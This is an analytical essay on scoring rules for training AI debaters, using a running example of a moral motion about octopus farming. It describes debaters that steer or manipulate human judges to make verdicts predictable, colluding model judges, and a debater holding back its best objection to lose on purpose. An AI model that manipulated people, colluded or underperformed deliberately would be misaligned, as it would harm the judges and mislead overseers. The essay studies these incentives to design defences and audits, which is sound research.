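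determinant = (both "correct" × both "incorrect") − (only the first "correct" × only the second "correct")

It does this separately for two halves of a batch of questions, multiplies the two results, and adds up the products over every pair that includes a given discriminator. A discriminator that always gives the same label scores zero. The system then adjusts how likely each discriminator is to give each label, without retraining the underlying models, and takes a majority vote.

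| Test | Best earlier method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| General academic questions (MMLU) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

Scores on the middle two tests improved substantially. The last result is still below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. On the harder science questions, the three discriminators started at 57%, 60% and 83% and all finished at 85% or 86%. Because these questions have an answer key, we can tell that the weaker models improved. On the octopus motion, the same convergence could mean that the models had learned something or had started to copy one another.

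### The gap on collusion

Neither method deals fully with participants that work together. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover only a participant that deceives on its own, and they call collusion a challenging problem that needs further research. In their early tests with four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. With an expert of 360 million parameters, honest participants mostly scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. A smaller expert may therefore help, but this evidence isn't strong enough for a designer to rely on it.

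Chen and colleagues say their design discourages collusion, but they don't test it against models that try to collude. They also describe their method as limited to factual questions. Their proof relies on conditional independence, which they consider natural because the discriminators run separately. That reason seems insufficient, because models that run separately can still make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. In this experiment, two of the three discriminators and the model they were checking were Qwen models or derived from them.

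A persuasive debater can create the same problem without the judges colluding. Suppose a debater argues for yes on 60% of many motions and for no on the rest, and the judges always follow it. Each judge's answer then predicts the others perfectly. Once the expert had learned this pattern, the judges would average 0.67 under Qiu and colleagues' score, compared with about 0.014 for the honest judges in the earlier example. This figure is also calculated, not measured. The determinant would also reward them. Both proofs exclude this case by assuming that each participant's answer depends only on their own private opinion.

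A designer could restore some independence among judges by scoring each one against judges who heard different debaters. This wouldn't work if the debaters were copies of one model that led every panel to the same verdicts.

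## Can a scoring rule make steering worthless?

A debater that forecasts honestly still has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q), and it can reduce that loss by pushing the panel towards agreement. No strictly proper rule that uses only one forecast and one verdict can remove this incentive, but a rule that uses two verdicts can.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, first prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts when forecasts influence outcomes. Their proof uses the fact that a slightly wrong forecast of an easy target can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 0.4 when the true probability is 0.25 loses 0.21 on average, while one who correctly says 0.5 loses 0.25. Suppose a panel moves to q = 0.25 if the debater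 publishes a forecast of 0.4, and otherwise stays at 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 would be accurate, but the debater scores better by publishing the inaccurate forecast of 0.4.

Boeken and colleagues construct a similar trap for essentially every rule that isn't constant. The traps are contrived, but a designer who knows nothing about how the judges respond can't rule them out. (The exponential rules described earlier assume a known limit on the response.)

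### Scoring only the gap

Their remedy is to penalise only the gap between the forecast and the probability that results from it. For a yes-or-no verdict, that gap is (p − q)², the part of the Brier loss that anticipation can reduce. The designer never observes q, but can estimate the gap from the votes of two judges:

penalty = (p − y₁)(p − y₂)

Each bracket averages p − q. If the judges vote independently once q is fixed, the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is (p − q)². The table shows the penalty for two forecasts on the octopus motion. (The figures for this panel are again arithmetic, and Boeken and colleagues don't discuss debate.)

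| | Forecast 0.6 | Forecast 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges vote yes | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| The judges split | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Both judges vote no | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Average penalty if q = 0.6 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average penalty if q = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |

An honest forecast has an average penalty of zero whether the panel is at 0.6 or 0.9, so the debater no longer gains the 0.15 it got under the Brier score for pushing the panel from 0.6 to 0.9.

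The rule is the Brier score with a refund. The penalty is the average of the Brier penalties for predicting two judges' votes, minus 0.5 if the judges disagree. A divided panel is harder to predict but produces more split votes, and on average the refunds cancel the extra loss. Since the refund doesn't depend on the forecast, telling which of two forecasts for the same panel is better takes no more votes than with the ordinary Brier score.

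Boeken and colleagues give a formula for any number of votes. If p̂ is the share of n judges who vote yes, their estimate of the gap is

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

When two judges agree, p̂ is 0 or 1, so the second term is zero and the first equals the product above. When they split, p̂ is 0.5 and the formula gives (0.5 − p)² − 0.25 = −p(1 − p), which is again the same product. For a larger panel, the formula averages the two-judge penalty over every pair of judges. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses the same kind of average over pairs to estimate a share and its square from crowd workers' votes.

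Boeken and colleagues prove that any unbiased estimate of the gap, however noisy, gives the right incentive. Noise still matters in training, because a debater that honestly forecasts 0.6 can receive anywhere from −0.24 to 0.36 on a single pair of votes.

The penalty also works when the judges see the forecast, provided some forecast would come true. On the panel that drifted towards the published number, the debater did best under the Brier score by announcing 0.85. The new penalty is 0.011 on average for 0.85 and zero for the honest 0.7. In the bank example, all three forecasts that come true now have zero penalty, so the AI has no reason to prefer a run. The designer doesn't need to know how strongly people respond, or to find a rival forecaster (which zero-sum scores require) or judges who haven't heard the debater. If a sound argument takes the panel from 0.6 to 0.7, the debater can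 forecast 0.7 without penalty.

### When the judges aren't independent

Two judges who always vote alike are in effect one judge, and the penalty is then the Brier penalty again. In general,

average penalty = (p − q)² + covariance of the two votes

If the votes have a correlation of r, their covariance is r·q(1 − q), so a fraction r of the old incentive to steer comes back. At a correlation of 0.2, the debater gains 0.03 by pushing the panel from 0.6 to 0.9. It gains 0.01 by forecasting 0.6 instead of guessing 0.5, so the push is worth more than the better forecast at any correlation above about 0.07.

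Judges' verdicts will be somewhat correlated if the judges discuss the motion during the week or watch the same documentary about octopuses. A designer can reduce this correlation by choosing judges who don't know one another and forbidding discussion, but discussion may be part of why a verdict a week later is worth having. Having judges vote at different times wouldn't help if the same documentary still influenced them all.

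The debater can also exploit differences between judges. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) models a question without an objective answer as an urn of valid human judgments, from which each rater's answer is an independent draw. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) warns that using a single distribution for everyone is a simplification. If the debater knows that one judge is a fish farmer and the other a vegan, it faces two probabilities, q₁ and q₂, and the average penalty for a forecast p becomes (p − q₁)(p − q₂). If a speech moves the judges from 0.6 each to 0.3 and 0.9, a forecast of 0.6 has an average penalty of −0.09, so the debater gains 0.09 by moving the judges in opposite directions.

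The designer can prevent this by drawing both judges at random from a large pool after the debater has written its speech and sealed its forecast. Each vote then has the same probability of being yes, the pool's average, so dividing the pool gains the debater nothing. Asking for a separate forecast for each judge, which reduced the gain from steering under the Brier score, isn't an option here because it would require two independent votes from the same person, who would remember her first.

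### When the debater is unsure of the panel

So far the debater has known q. If it instead thinks q is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, its best forecast is 0.6, which is off by 0.2 either way and gives an average penalty of 0.04. If it has a speech that reliably moves the panel to 0.9, it can give the speech, forecast 0.9 and avoid that penalty.

This incentive is to make the panel's votes predictable, not necessarily unanimous. A speech that reliably split the judges evenly would help the debater's prediction score just as much. In practice, though, a nearly unanimous panel may be the easiest to predict, because it leaves little room for surprise.

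The debater can't gain more from steering than it was losing by not knowing the panel's position. A debater that knows the position to within five percentage points can gain at most 0.0025. But another refund can't remove this remaining incentive, because the debater could also save the 0.04 by studying the panel. If the designer refunded it, the debater would have no reason to learn anything about the judges.

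A designer could at least measure this ignorance. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two independent human answers to the same question, giving it the first answer before it predicts the second. Seeing the first answer should change the second prediction only if the model is uncertain how people's answers are distributed, and the size of the change shows how uncertain it is. The unsure octopus debater should predict a 0.6 chance that the first judge votes yes and, after learning that she did, a 0.667 chance that the second judge does too. Multiplying 0.6 by the increase of 0.067 gives 0.04, which is the penalty the debater expects.

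Johnson and colleagues found that their method estimated a model's ignorance better than existing techniques did on ambiguous images that people label differently. They also point out that one answer per question is generally not enough to tell ignorance from real disagreement without further assumptions. If a debater were well calibrated on pairs of votes, a designer who asked it for both numbers before the speeches would learn roughly how much it stood to gain from steering.

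### Steering for other reasons

Even with ideal judges and a debater that knows them perfectly, the rule removes the reward for steering but doesn't penalize it. A debater that uses a misleading anecdote to move the panel to 0.9 and forecasts 0.9 gets zero penalty, the same as one that leaves the judges alone. If it learned to manipulate people in earlier training, this penalty gives it no reason to stop.

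A separate reward for winning also remains. With weight w on winning and k on the forecast, an honest debater on the yes side expects

total = w·q + k

Each percentage point of support is now worth the same at every q, as in ordinary debate. The weaker side can't gain by giving up, and the leading side gets no extra reward for winning over the last dissenters. But the debater still earns w for every point of support it wins by whatever means, so the designer has to rely on the opponent to make bad arguments fail.

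The rule does remove one harmful incentive. Under the Brier score, a debater rewarded only for its forecasts loses 0.15 if it raises a sound objection that moves a confident panel from 0.9 back to 0.6. Under this rule, raising the objection doesn't change the debater's forecast score, so it needs some other incentive to look for one.

### Forecasting the verdict for each transcript

Boeken and colleagues also consider conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under each of several circumstances. In their example, the government imposes social distancing if many Covid-19 cases are forecast, which prevents them, and does nothing if few are forecast, which lets cases rise. Neither forecast can be right, but a forecaster could correctly say "many cases without distancing, few with it". The government's choice of policy doesn't affect whether either half of that forecast is true.

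For the octopus debater, the circumstance is the transcript, meaning everything the judges read. The debater would forecast the verdict for each possible transcript. A language model can make this forecast for any transcript it is shown, so nobody has to list them all.

This fixes the target only if the transcript captures every way the forecast can affect the verdict. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a designer knows only what influences what, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only under that condition. The condition holds if the forecast is sealed, or if it is published and included in the transcript.

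Fixing the target still leaves the debater with a motive to bring about the transcript whose verdict is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues show this by applying the Brier score to Othman and Sandholm's example, in which an adviser disparages an action with a 50% chance of success so that the decision-maker takes one with a 25% chance. Honesty earns −0.25 on average and the false 20% earns −0.19. (They write the score as −(p − y)², so it is always 1 lower than the scores used here.)

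A debater wouldn't even have to lie, since it writes part of the transcript itself.

If the designer penalises only the gap, the honest forecaster and the liar both have an expected score of zero. Lying no longer gives an advantage, but it isn't penalised either, because the penalty applies only to forecasts for circumstances that actually arise.

Boeken and colleagues also extend the earlier remedy of giving an adviser a share in the decision-maker's gains. They add a small multiple of the Brier score to give the adviser a reason to forecast accurately too. In the example, success is worth 1, so the better action is worth 0.25 more on average, and any multiple below 0.25 works. Like the original remedy, this requires the designer to prefer one verdict.

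### Choosing at random

A decision-maker can test the false 20% forecast by sometimes choosing at random. If she ignores the forecasts and tosses a coin a third of the time, she tries the action the liar disparaged one time in six. The liar's average gap penalty then rises to 0.015, while the honest forecaster's stays at zero.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster can still gain by lying even if the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random. In another of Boeken and colleagues' examples, she again chooses by coin toss a third of the time. Otherwise, she takes the 25% action only if the forecaster rates it at 40% or more and the other action at 40% or less. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.24, and one that falsely says 40% for both actions expects −0.22.

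Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), make random choice work with ordinary proper scores by dividing each score by the probability of the action chosen. A forecast for an action with a 10% chance has its score multiplied by ten if that action is chosen. On average, the forecaster receives the sum of its scores for all the actions, whatever their probabilities, so it gains nothing by influencing the choice. In the two-action example, an honest forecast scores about −0.44 and the false 20% forecast about −0.53.

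They prove that no such scheme can strictly reward honesty unless every action has some chance of being taken. As the smallest of these chances shrinks, the multiplier grows, and the most the decision-maker might have to pay grows without limit. In their example, a project manager who wants advice on which of two developers to hire would have to commit to sometimes hiring the one she expects to be slower, which they call "simply not credible behavior". *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of observable proxies for the consequences instead, so that the manager can always hire the better developer.

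Choosing at random does less harm in a debate, because no one has to hire the wrong person. A debater could write two speeches and forecast the verdict after each, and the designer could draw one by lot. But if the score is divided by the probability of drawing that speech, the debater's expected score is the sum of two Brier scores, and it could raise both by writing speeches that each make the panel nearly unanimous. Dividing by the probability removes the debater's interest in which speech the designer draws but not in how the speeches affect the panel, whereas the two-judge penalty removes both.

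### Fining the forecaster

A designer might instead punish dishonest forecasts directly. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Alan Chan assumes that an auditor may catch a forecaster who misreports, and that the chance of this grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability before the forecast influenced anything.

Chan proves that fines don't make a strictly proper rule safe, however large they are. Like the Brier penalty for inaccuracy, the fine is almost nothing for a tiny exaggeration, so some exaggeration always pays unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. On the drifting octopus panel, if the expected fine is c times the squared distance from 0.7, the debater does best to announce

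forecast = 0.7 + 0.12/(0.8 + 2c)

Without a fine, this is 0.85, as found earlier. It falls to 0.743 when c is 1 and to 0.706 when c is 10, but never reaches 0.7.

He also considers a panel that moves back towards an even split when the forecast is extreme, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because everyone says she has already won. The best forecast is then not extreme enough, and again no fine fully corrects it.

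Chan proposes to stop paying for accuracy and instead pay the forecaster a constant amount, minus any fine from the audit. The forecaster can then affect only the fine, so it does best to report the true probability. He doubts that this would work for algorithms, because it is unclear how anyone would fine one. That seems a minor problem for a debater in training, since the fine can be deducted from its reward. His more serious doubt is that the audit needs some knowledge of the true probability, and an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one.

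The two-judge penalty can be seen as a salary with an automatic audit, in which the second vote replaces the auditor's knowledge. Unlike an audit based on the undisturbed value of 0.6, the penalty compares the forecast with q after the debater has spoken. Such an audit would fine a debater that moved the panel to 0.9 and forecast 0.9, so it could penalize steering as well as leave it unrewarded.

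### What an auditor could check

An auditor can't look up the right verdict on a moral question, or observe what this panel would have concluded without the debate. She can check the factual claims in the speeches, and she can show randomly chosen forecasts to different judges to test whether the forecast itself influenced their votes.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many people such an experiment needs. A coin toss decides whether each person receives a prediction of yes or of no, and a standard statistical test compares the outcomes in the two groups. If a share a of one group says yes and a share b of the other, the number of people needed in each group is about

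N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

If 70% of octopus judges vote yes after seeing a forecast of yes and 50% after seeing a forecast of no, the auditor needs about 47 judges in each group for a roughly even chance of detecting the effect. For a gap of five points around the same average, she needs about 740. In Gower-Winter and Krempl's simulations, even 10,000 people per group weren't enough when the two shares were almost equal.

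They assume that predictions influence everyone the same way. If half the octopus judges follow the forecast and half defy it, the effects could cancel out and the auditor would find nothing.

The same formula applies when the auditor withholds speeches at random. Severe steering takes few judges to detect, about 16 in each group for a speech that moves them from 0.6 to 0.9. But a fine based on the size of that shift would be the same for a debater that had told the panel something true and important as for one that had misled it.

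## How can manufactured agreement be recognised on a moral question?

An auditor who finds that a debate moved the octopus panel from 0.6 to 0.9 still has to work out how much of that shift the forecast reward caused, and whether the debater achieved it by fair means. An experiment can measure the effect of the reward, but philosophers disagree about what counts as fair means.

Not every change in a judge's answer is suspect. Debate has made judges more accurate on some factual questions, which required some of them to change their answers. Held-out judges aren't influenced by the debater, but they also can't learn from it.

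### Measuring how much the debater caused

The experiment varies two things independently: whether the judges hear the debate, and whether the debaters' training rewarded their forecasts. The designer trains some debaters only to win and others both to win and to forecast, then assigns judges to four groups at random. The shares voting yes on the octopus motion might look like this. (All figures for the panel in this section are invented or calculated.)

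| | Debaters rewarded only for winning | Debaters also rewarded for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Judges hear no debate | 60% | 60% |
| Judges hear the debate | 50% | 60% |

The ordinary debaters brought the panel down to 50%, so the forecast reward seems to have made a difference of ten points. An auditor who looked only at the right-hand column would conclude that the debate had no effect. Perhaps the debater on the less popular side held back its best objection, because it can sometimes score higher by losing on purpose. A debater can therefore manufacture agreement by preventing a change of mind as well as by causing one.

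Detecting a gap of this size takes many judges. If the two true shares are a and b, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires this many in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

That is about 385 votes when comparing 50% with 60%. The formula assumes independent votes, but judges who hear the same speeches tend to vote alike. If ten judges hear each debate and their votes have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises to about 730. Training runs also differ by chance, so the designer needs several debaters trained under each reward before she can attribute the gap to the reward.

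An auditor who compares only the share of yes votes can miss a debater that pushes some panels towards yes and others towards no, because the average may stay the same. The auditor should also count how often two judges on the same panel agree. If each judge votes yes with probability q, two judges agree 52% of the time when q is 0.6 and 82% of the time when q is 0.9 or 0.1.

### Swapping sides

A side-swap test can be run on a single debater. The debater argues yes in front of half the panels and no in front of the rest, always against the same opponent. If 80% of judges vote yes when it argues yes and 35% do when it argues no, the 45-point difference comes from the side it was assigned, because the motion and the facts about octopuses are the same both times. With 100 judges in each half, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points.

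Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran a similar test without an opponent. Each of 1,092 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference of about 26 points between the two assignments.

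People's moral views can also depend on which chatbot they are assigned. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots, chosen at random. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other from consequences. Afterwards, people leaned more towards the kind of reasoning their chatbot had used. This shows that the choice of chatbot mattered. It is less clear how far each one changed people's views, because the experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot.

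A small gap in a side-swap test doesn't rule out manipulation. If the two debaters are copies of one model, swapping them changes nothing, so the gap will be close to zero even if both mislead the judges. The gap will also be small if a debater argues hard for yes but gives up when it has to argue no, because the panel then votes yes either way. A large gap doesn't prove manipulation either, since a debater that knows more than its opponent may have better arguments for whichever side it gets.

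### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give the exact definition of the measure that earlier set a limit on the gain from steering. Let z(u) be what person u does now, and let z_f(u) be what she would do if the company took action f. Then

performative power = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

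For a debater, the people are judges, their behaviour is their vote, and the actions are the speeches it could give. Performative power is the largest effect that any of these speeches could have, so the effect of one speech is a lower bound. If the panel would have voted 60% yes without the debater, the side-swap figures of 80% and 35% are shifts of 20 and 25 points, so the debater's performative power is at least 0.25. Even without knowing the 60%, the auditor could infer from the 45-point gap that one of the assignments moved the panel by at least 22.5 points.

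The true figure may be much higher. The debater may have better speeches, and an experiment with one vote per judge shows only the net change, whereas the definition averages the changes in individual people. If a speech moved a fifth of the panel from no to yes and another fifth from yes to no, the totals would not change, even though 40% of the judges had changed their votes.

Hardt and colleagues also propose a swap, for online platforms. If a website displays one item more prominently than another, exchanging their positions shows how much position alone affects what people choose, which gives a lower bound on the platform's power. Applying the result to all users at once requires assuming that what one person sees doesn't affect what another does. Judges of the octopus question who talk to each other during the week would violate the same assumption.

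In one of their models, competition between two firms reduces the performative power of both to zero, because customers can always choose the firm that treats them better. Judges have to listen to both debaters, so this result doesn't carry over directly to debate. Their warning that colluding firms can regain the power of a monopoly is more relevant.

An auditor can estimate performative power without knowing the debater's goals or how it works, but the measure doesn't distinguish good influence from bad.

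### What would make the influence legitimate?

The simplest standard is that influence is legitimate if it moves people towards the truth. Costello and colleagues could apply this standard because an automated fact-check rated 91% of their participants' conspiracy theories false. In a later experiment, they gave the truth an advantage by telling GPT-4o, now with its usual safeguards, to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against the theories, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them, compared with a rise of 11.9 points without the instruction.

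Nobody can apply this standard to the octopus motion without first knowing whether octopus farming is wrong. The standard is also too generous. Suppose octopus farming is wrong, and the debater persuades the panel with a horrifying story about a farm that never existed. The judges have moved towards the truth, but most people would say the debater cheated. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception like this as a "process harm", because it always circumvents rational decision-making.

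Some philosophers therefore ask whether an influence tracks reasons. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) describes Moti Gorin's version of this view, in which manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. An auditor could partly test for this by giving the debater a briefing with strong evidence that octopuses feel pain, then one with strong evidence that they don't, and checking whether it drops the claims that have lost their support.

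A theory has to specify which kind of reasons the influence should track, since there are many, including moral and prudential ones. If the kind is the moral reasons that really bear on octopus farming, the auditor again needs to know the answer to the motion. One reply is that judges on both sides already share some standards, such as requiring evidence for claims about pain, and the auditor can enforce those without settling anything else.

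Another approach is to ask what the judges would conclude after enough reflection. According to ideal-observer theories, which Roderick Firth defended in 1952, an act is wrong if someone fully informed, impartial and consistent would disapprove of it. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people start with the views they hold and adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. A judge who thinks it is wrong to cause pain for a luxury, but sees nothing wrong with eating octopus, would have to revise one of these views or find a relevant fact that reconciles them. By either standard, a verdict looks manufactured if the judge would abandon it after reflecting with full knowledge of how the debater had persuaded her.

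But the debater may have influenced the starting point of a judge's reflection. If it has reshaped her sympathies, she could think for a year and reach a perfectly coherent view that she would never have reached otherwise. A defender of this standard could ask judges who heard opposite sides to reflect separately, and trust only the conclusions they share, but on a contested motion they may not share any.

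Under a fourth standard, agreement isn't manufactured if the judges reached it through a fair procedure, whatever they decided. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, forbid speakers to appeal to reasons they don't themselves accept or emotions they don't share. An AI debater assigned its side by coin toss can hardly meet these conditions, and it is unclear whether it accepts reasons or shares emotions at all. A lawyer who argues whichever case she is given has a similar problem. One could reply that fairness should be judged across the whole exchange, in which both sides have equal time, each can answer the other, and the judges know that the designer assigned the sides.

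A fair procedure can still lead to a bad verdict, since two copies of a model might follow every rule and overlook the same objection. Defenders of the procedural standard can accept this, just as people accept that a fair trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. They can also test the procedure on questions with known answers and fix the rules that let false claims succeed. The procedural standard is probably the most practical one for a designer, because she can check whether the debaters followed the rules without knowing what the panel should have concluded. She still has to decide which tactics the rules should forbid.

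### Which tactics are manipulative?

Philosophical accounts of manipulation offer several answers. The table applies the main accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to an octopus debater and gives a difficult case for each.

| Account | The debater manipulates the judges if it | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Affects them in ways they don't notice | Nagging and guilt trips are obvious, but still seem manipulative |
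| Non-rational influence | Moves them by something other than reasons | Graphic warnings about smoking don't seem manipulative |
| Trickery | Gives them false beliefs, misplaced attention or unsuitable emotions | Peer pressure can work without any trick |
| Pressure | Makes it costly for them to disagree | Misdirection works without any pressure |

Those who think manipulation must be hidden can reply that only the intention behind the influence has to be hidden. That doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, whose intention is clear. But it does raise the question of whether a debater's intention is hidden. The octopus judges know that the debater is trying to persuade them, but they may not know that it earns more if they all agree.

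A definition of manipulation that includes both trickery and pressure covers more cases, but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle suggests that both work by causing a mistake. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure makes her act against her better judgment.

Most of these accounts were written about human manipulators, who have beliefs and intentions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* discusses the influential trickery account, which says that a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator regards as norms of belief, desire or emotion. It is hard to say what an AI debater regards as a norm, and the paper argues that the account "fails where it matters most". *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. It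 treats deception as manipulation that works through false beliefs, and acknowledges that this is broader than the ordinary meaning, which usually requires an intent to deceive.

Michael Klenk argues that manipulation requires only negligence, which means using a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This describes a debater rewarded only for winning votes and forecasting verdicts, because it earns the same reward for a sound argument as for an equally effective bad one. But the debater might then count as manipulative even when its argument is sound and the judges are right to accept it, so the account is more useful for criticising a reward than for deciding whether to trust a particular verdict.

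A designer can make progress without settling the definition. Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, it matters more to identify the specific feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem. The rules of an octopus debate could forbid debaters from inventing facts or predicting how most people will vote, and require each debater to disclose the strongest objection it knows of.

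Framing is harder to regulate, because every speech has to begin with something. A debater that always opens with a picture of an octopus in a bare tank could argue that any other opening would also have influenced the judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers but still isn't entitled to push a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Likewise, a debater has to choose some opening, but it may still be at fault for choosing the one that best exploits the judges' weaknesses.

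### The earlier self or the later self

All these standards require someone to decide whose judgment counts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* for AI systems that change what people want. They define influence by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and then ask which version of the person should evaluate the result.

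In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see any, but if the system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first exposure scores −100 points by Bob's original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. If the system scores each exposure by what Bob wants at the time, its total is positive by the third. Bob would then be grateful for something he would have objected to at the start.

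Most people side with the earlier Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For example, a judge might enjoy eating octopus and not want anyone to put her off it, then hear a sound argument, change her mind, and be glad she did. Anyone who sides with her later self but with the earlier Bob must be relying on a moral view about the two changes, because the numbers are the same.

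They compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences an AI system should satisfy, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. Five of the eight correspond roughly to choices in the octopus debate.

| Whose judgment counts | In the octopus debate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The later self | The judge a week after the debate | Rewards any influence that the judge ends up approving of |
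| The earlier self | The judge before the debate | Can lock in views she would have been right to change |
| The self without the AI | A judge who never heard the debate | Gives up any improvement the AI could bring |
| An ideal self | The judge after ideal reflection | Someone has to decide what counts as ideal |
| Every possible self | Each version of the judge must prefer the debate to no debate | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

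If debaters are rewarded for forecasting the verdict a judge gives a week later, only the judge's later view counts. Carroll and colleagues describe the corresponding objective as "carte blanche for influence incentives", because it gives no weight to the earlier self's evaluations. Requiring approval from every possible version of the judge is much safer, but on a contested moral motion it would rule out most persuasion, including good arguments that people don't want to hear.

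Before the debate, each judge could say which kinds of influence she would accept, such as new facts or comparisons with other animals, and which she would reject. This is one way to respect her earlier self without locking in the opinions she held then. It is still a moral choice, because it lets her earlier self set the acceptable methods while leaving the verdict to her later self. But it would let the auditor check the speeches against standards that the debater had no chance to change.

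### What an auditor can look for

One practical sign that doesn't require a complete theory is whether the new opinion lasts. An opinion that disappears within days may have come from politeness or a passing mood. Lyu and colleagues take the fact that their effects lasted as evidence that people had internalised the chatbots' moral principles. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards moral rules, and by 0.98 in how strongly they leaned towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

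Persistence is good evidence against mere politeness, but it doesn't show that the influence was legitimate. The two groups had discussed the same dilemmas, and a random draw had decided which way each group moved. Both shifts lasted, so an auditor couldn't have used persistence to tell which one, if either, had good reasons behind it. Sound arguments can also lose their effect because people forget them.

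An auditor could also check whether a judge's new opinion affects related ones, such as their view of squid farming. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot's overall effect on how immoral people considered an act was still present after two weeks, but its overall effect on how severely they would punish the act was not. That might suggest a shallow change of mind, although the researchers had only told the chatbot to target immorality. But misleading arguments can also affect related beliefs. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, people whom the AI persuaded of one conspiracy theory also came to believe more in others.

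A second sign is that judges change their verdict when they hear the best argument against it. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, then told participants that it had misled them and had it rebut its false claims in another conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment.

On a factual question, that is an encouraging result. On the octopus motion, a fall below the starting point would be ambiguous, because the rebuttal might itself have been manipulative. A manufactured verdict may also survive because nobody found the best counter-argument, and a clever fallacy may overturn a sound verdict.

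The side-swap test can help identify manufactured agreement. Suppose 80% of judges vote yes when the debater argues yes and 35% when it argues no, and each group then hears the best case for the other side. If the shares move to 62% and 57%, the gap is only five points, and the remaining agreement owes little to which side the debater took. If they move only to 75% and 40%, the verdict still depends heavily on which side the debater took. Even if the shares converge completely, both groups might believe the same false claim about octopuses.

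The third sign is that judges stop endorsing the verdict once they learn how the debater persuaded them. Asking them beforehand whether the debater treated them fairly reveals little. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people rated the AI's arguments more highly when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, and rated it about equally unbiased in both cases.

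Disclosure gives judges something specific to evaluate. The auditor might tell them that the debater earned more when they agreed, that it knew of an objection it didn't mention, and that the farm in its story doesn't exist. How much this would change their minds is uncertain. Costello and colleagues combined disclosure with a rebuttal, so nobody can tell how much of the 19.2-point fall came from disclosure. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

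A judge may also endorse the tactics because they worked, just as Bob, after being exposed to conspiracy theories, endorses that exposure. Other judges may feel tricked and reject a conclusion that has good support. To distinguish resentment from reconsideration, the auditor can make similar disclosures about a debater that argued honestly. If the share of judges answering yes falls by 15 points after both disclosures, the judges are probably reacting to the idea of a paid persuader. If it falls by 15 points for the debater that used the tactics but only 2 for the honest one, they probably object to the tactics.

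All of this assumes that the auditor knows which tactics the debater used. She can find invented facts by checking the debater's claims, and missing objections by asking other experts. But training may have taught the debater to use a certain rhythm or order of examples because judges respond to it. The auditor may not recognise this as a tactic, and if neither she nor the judges have noticed it, she can't ask them whether they endorse it.
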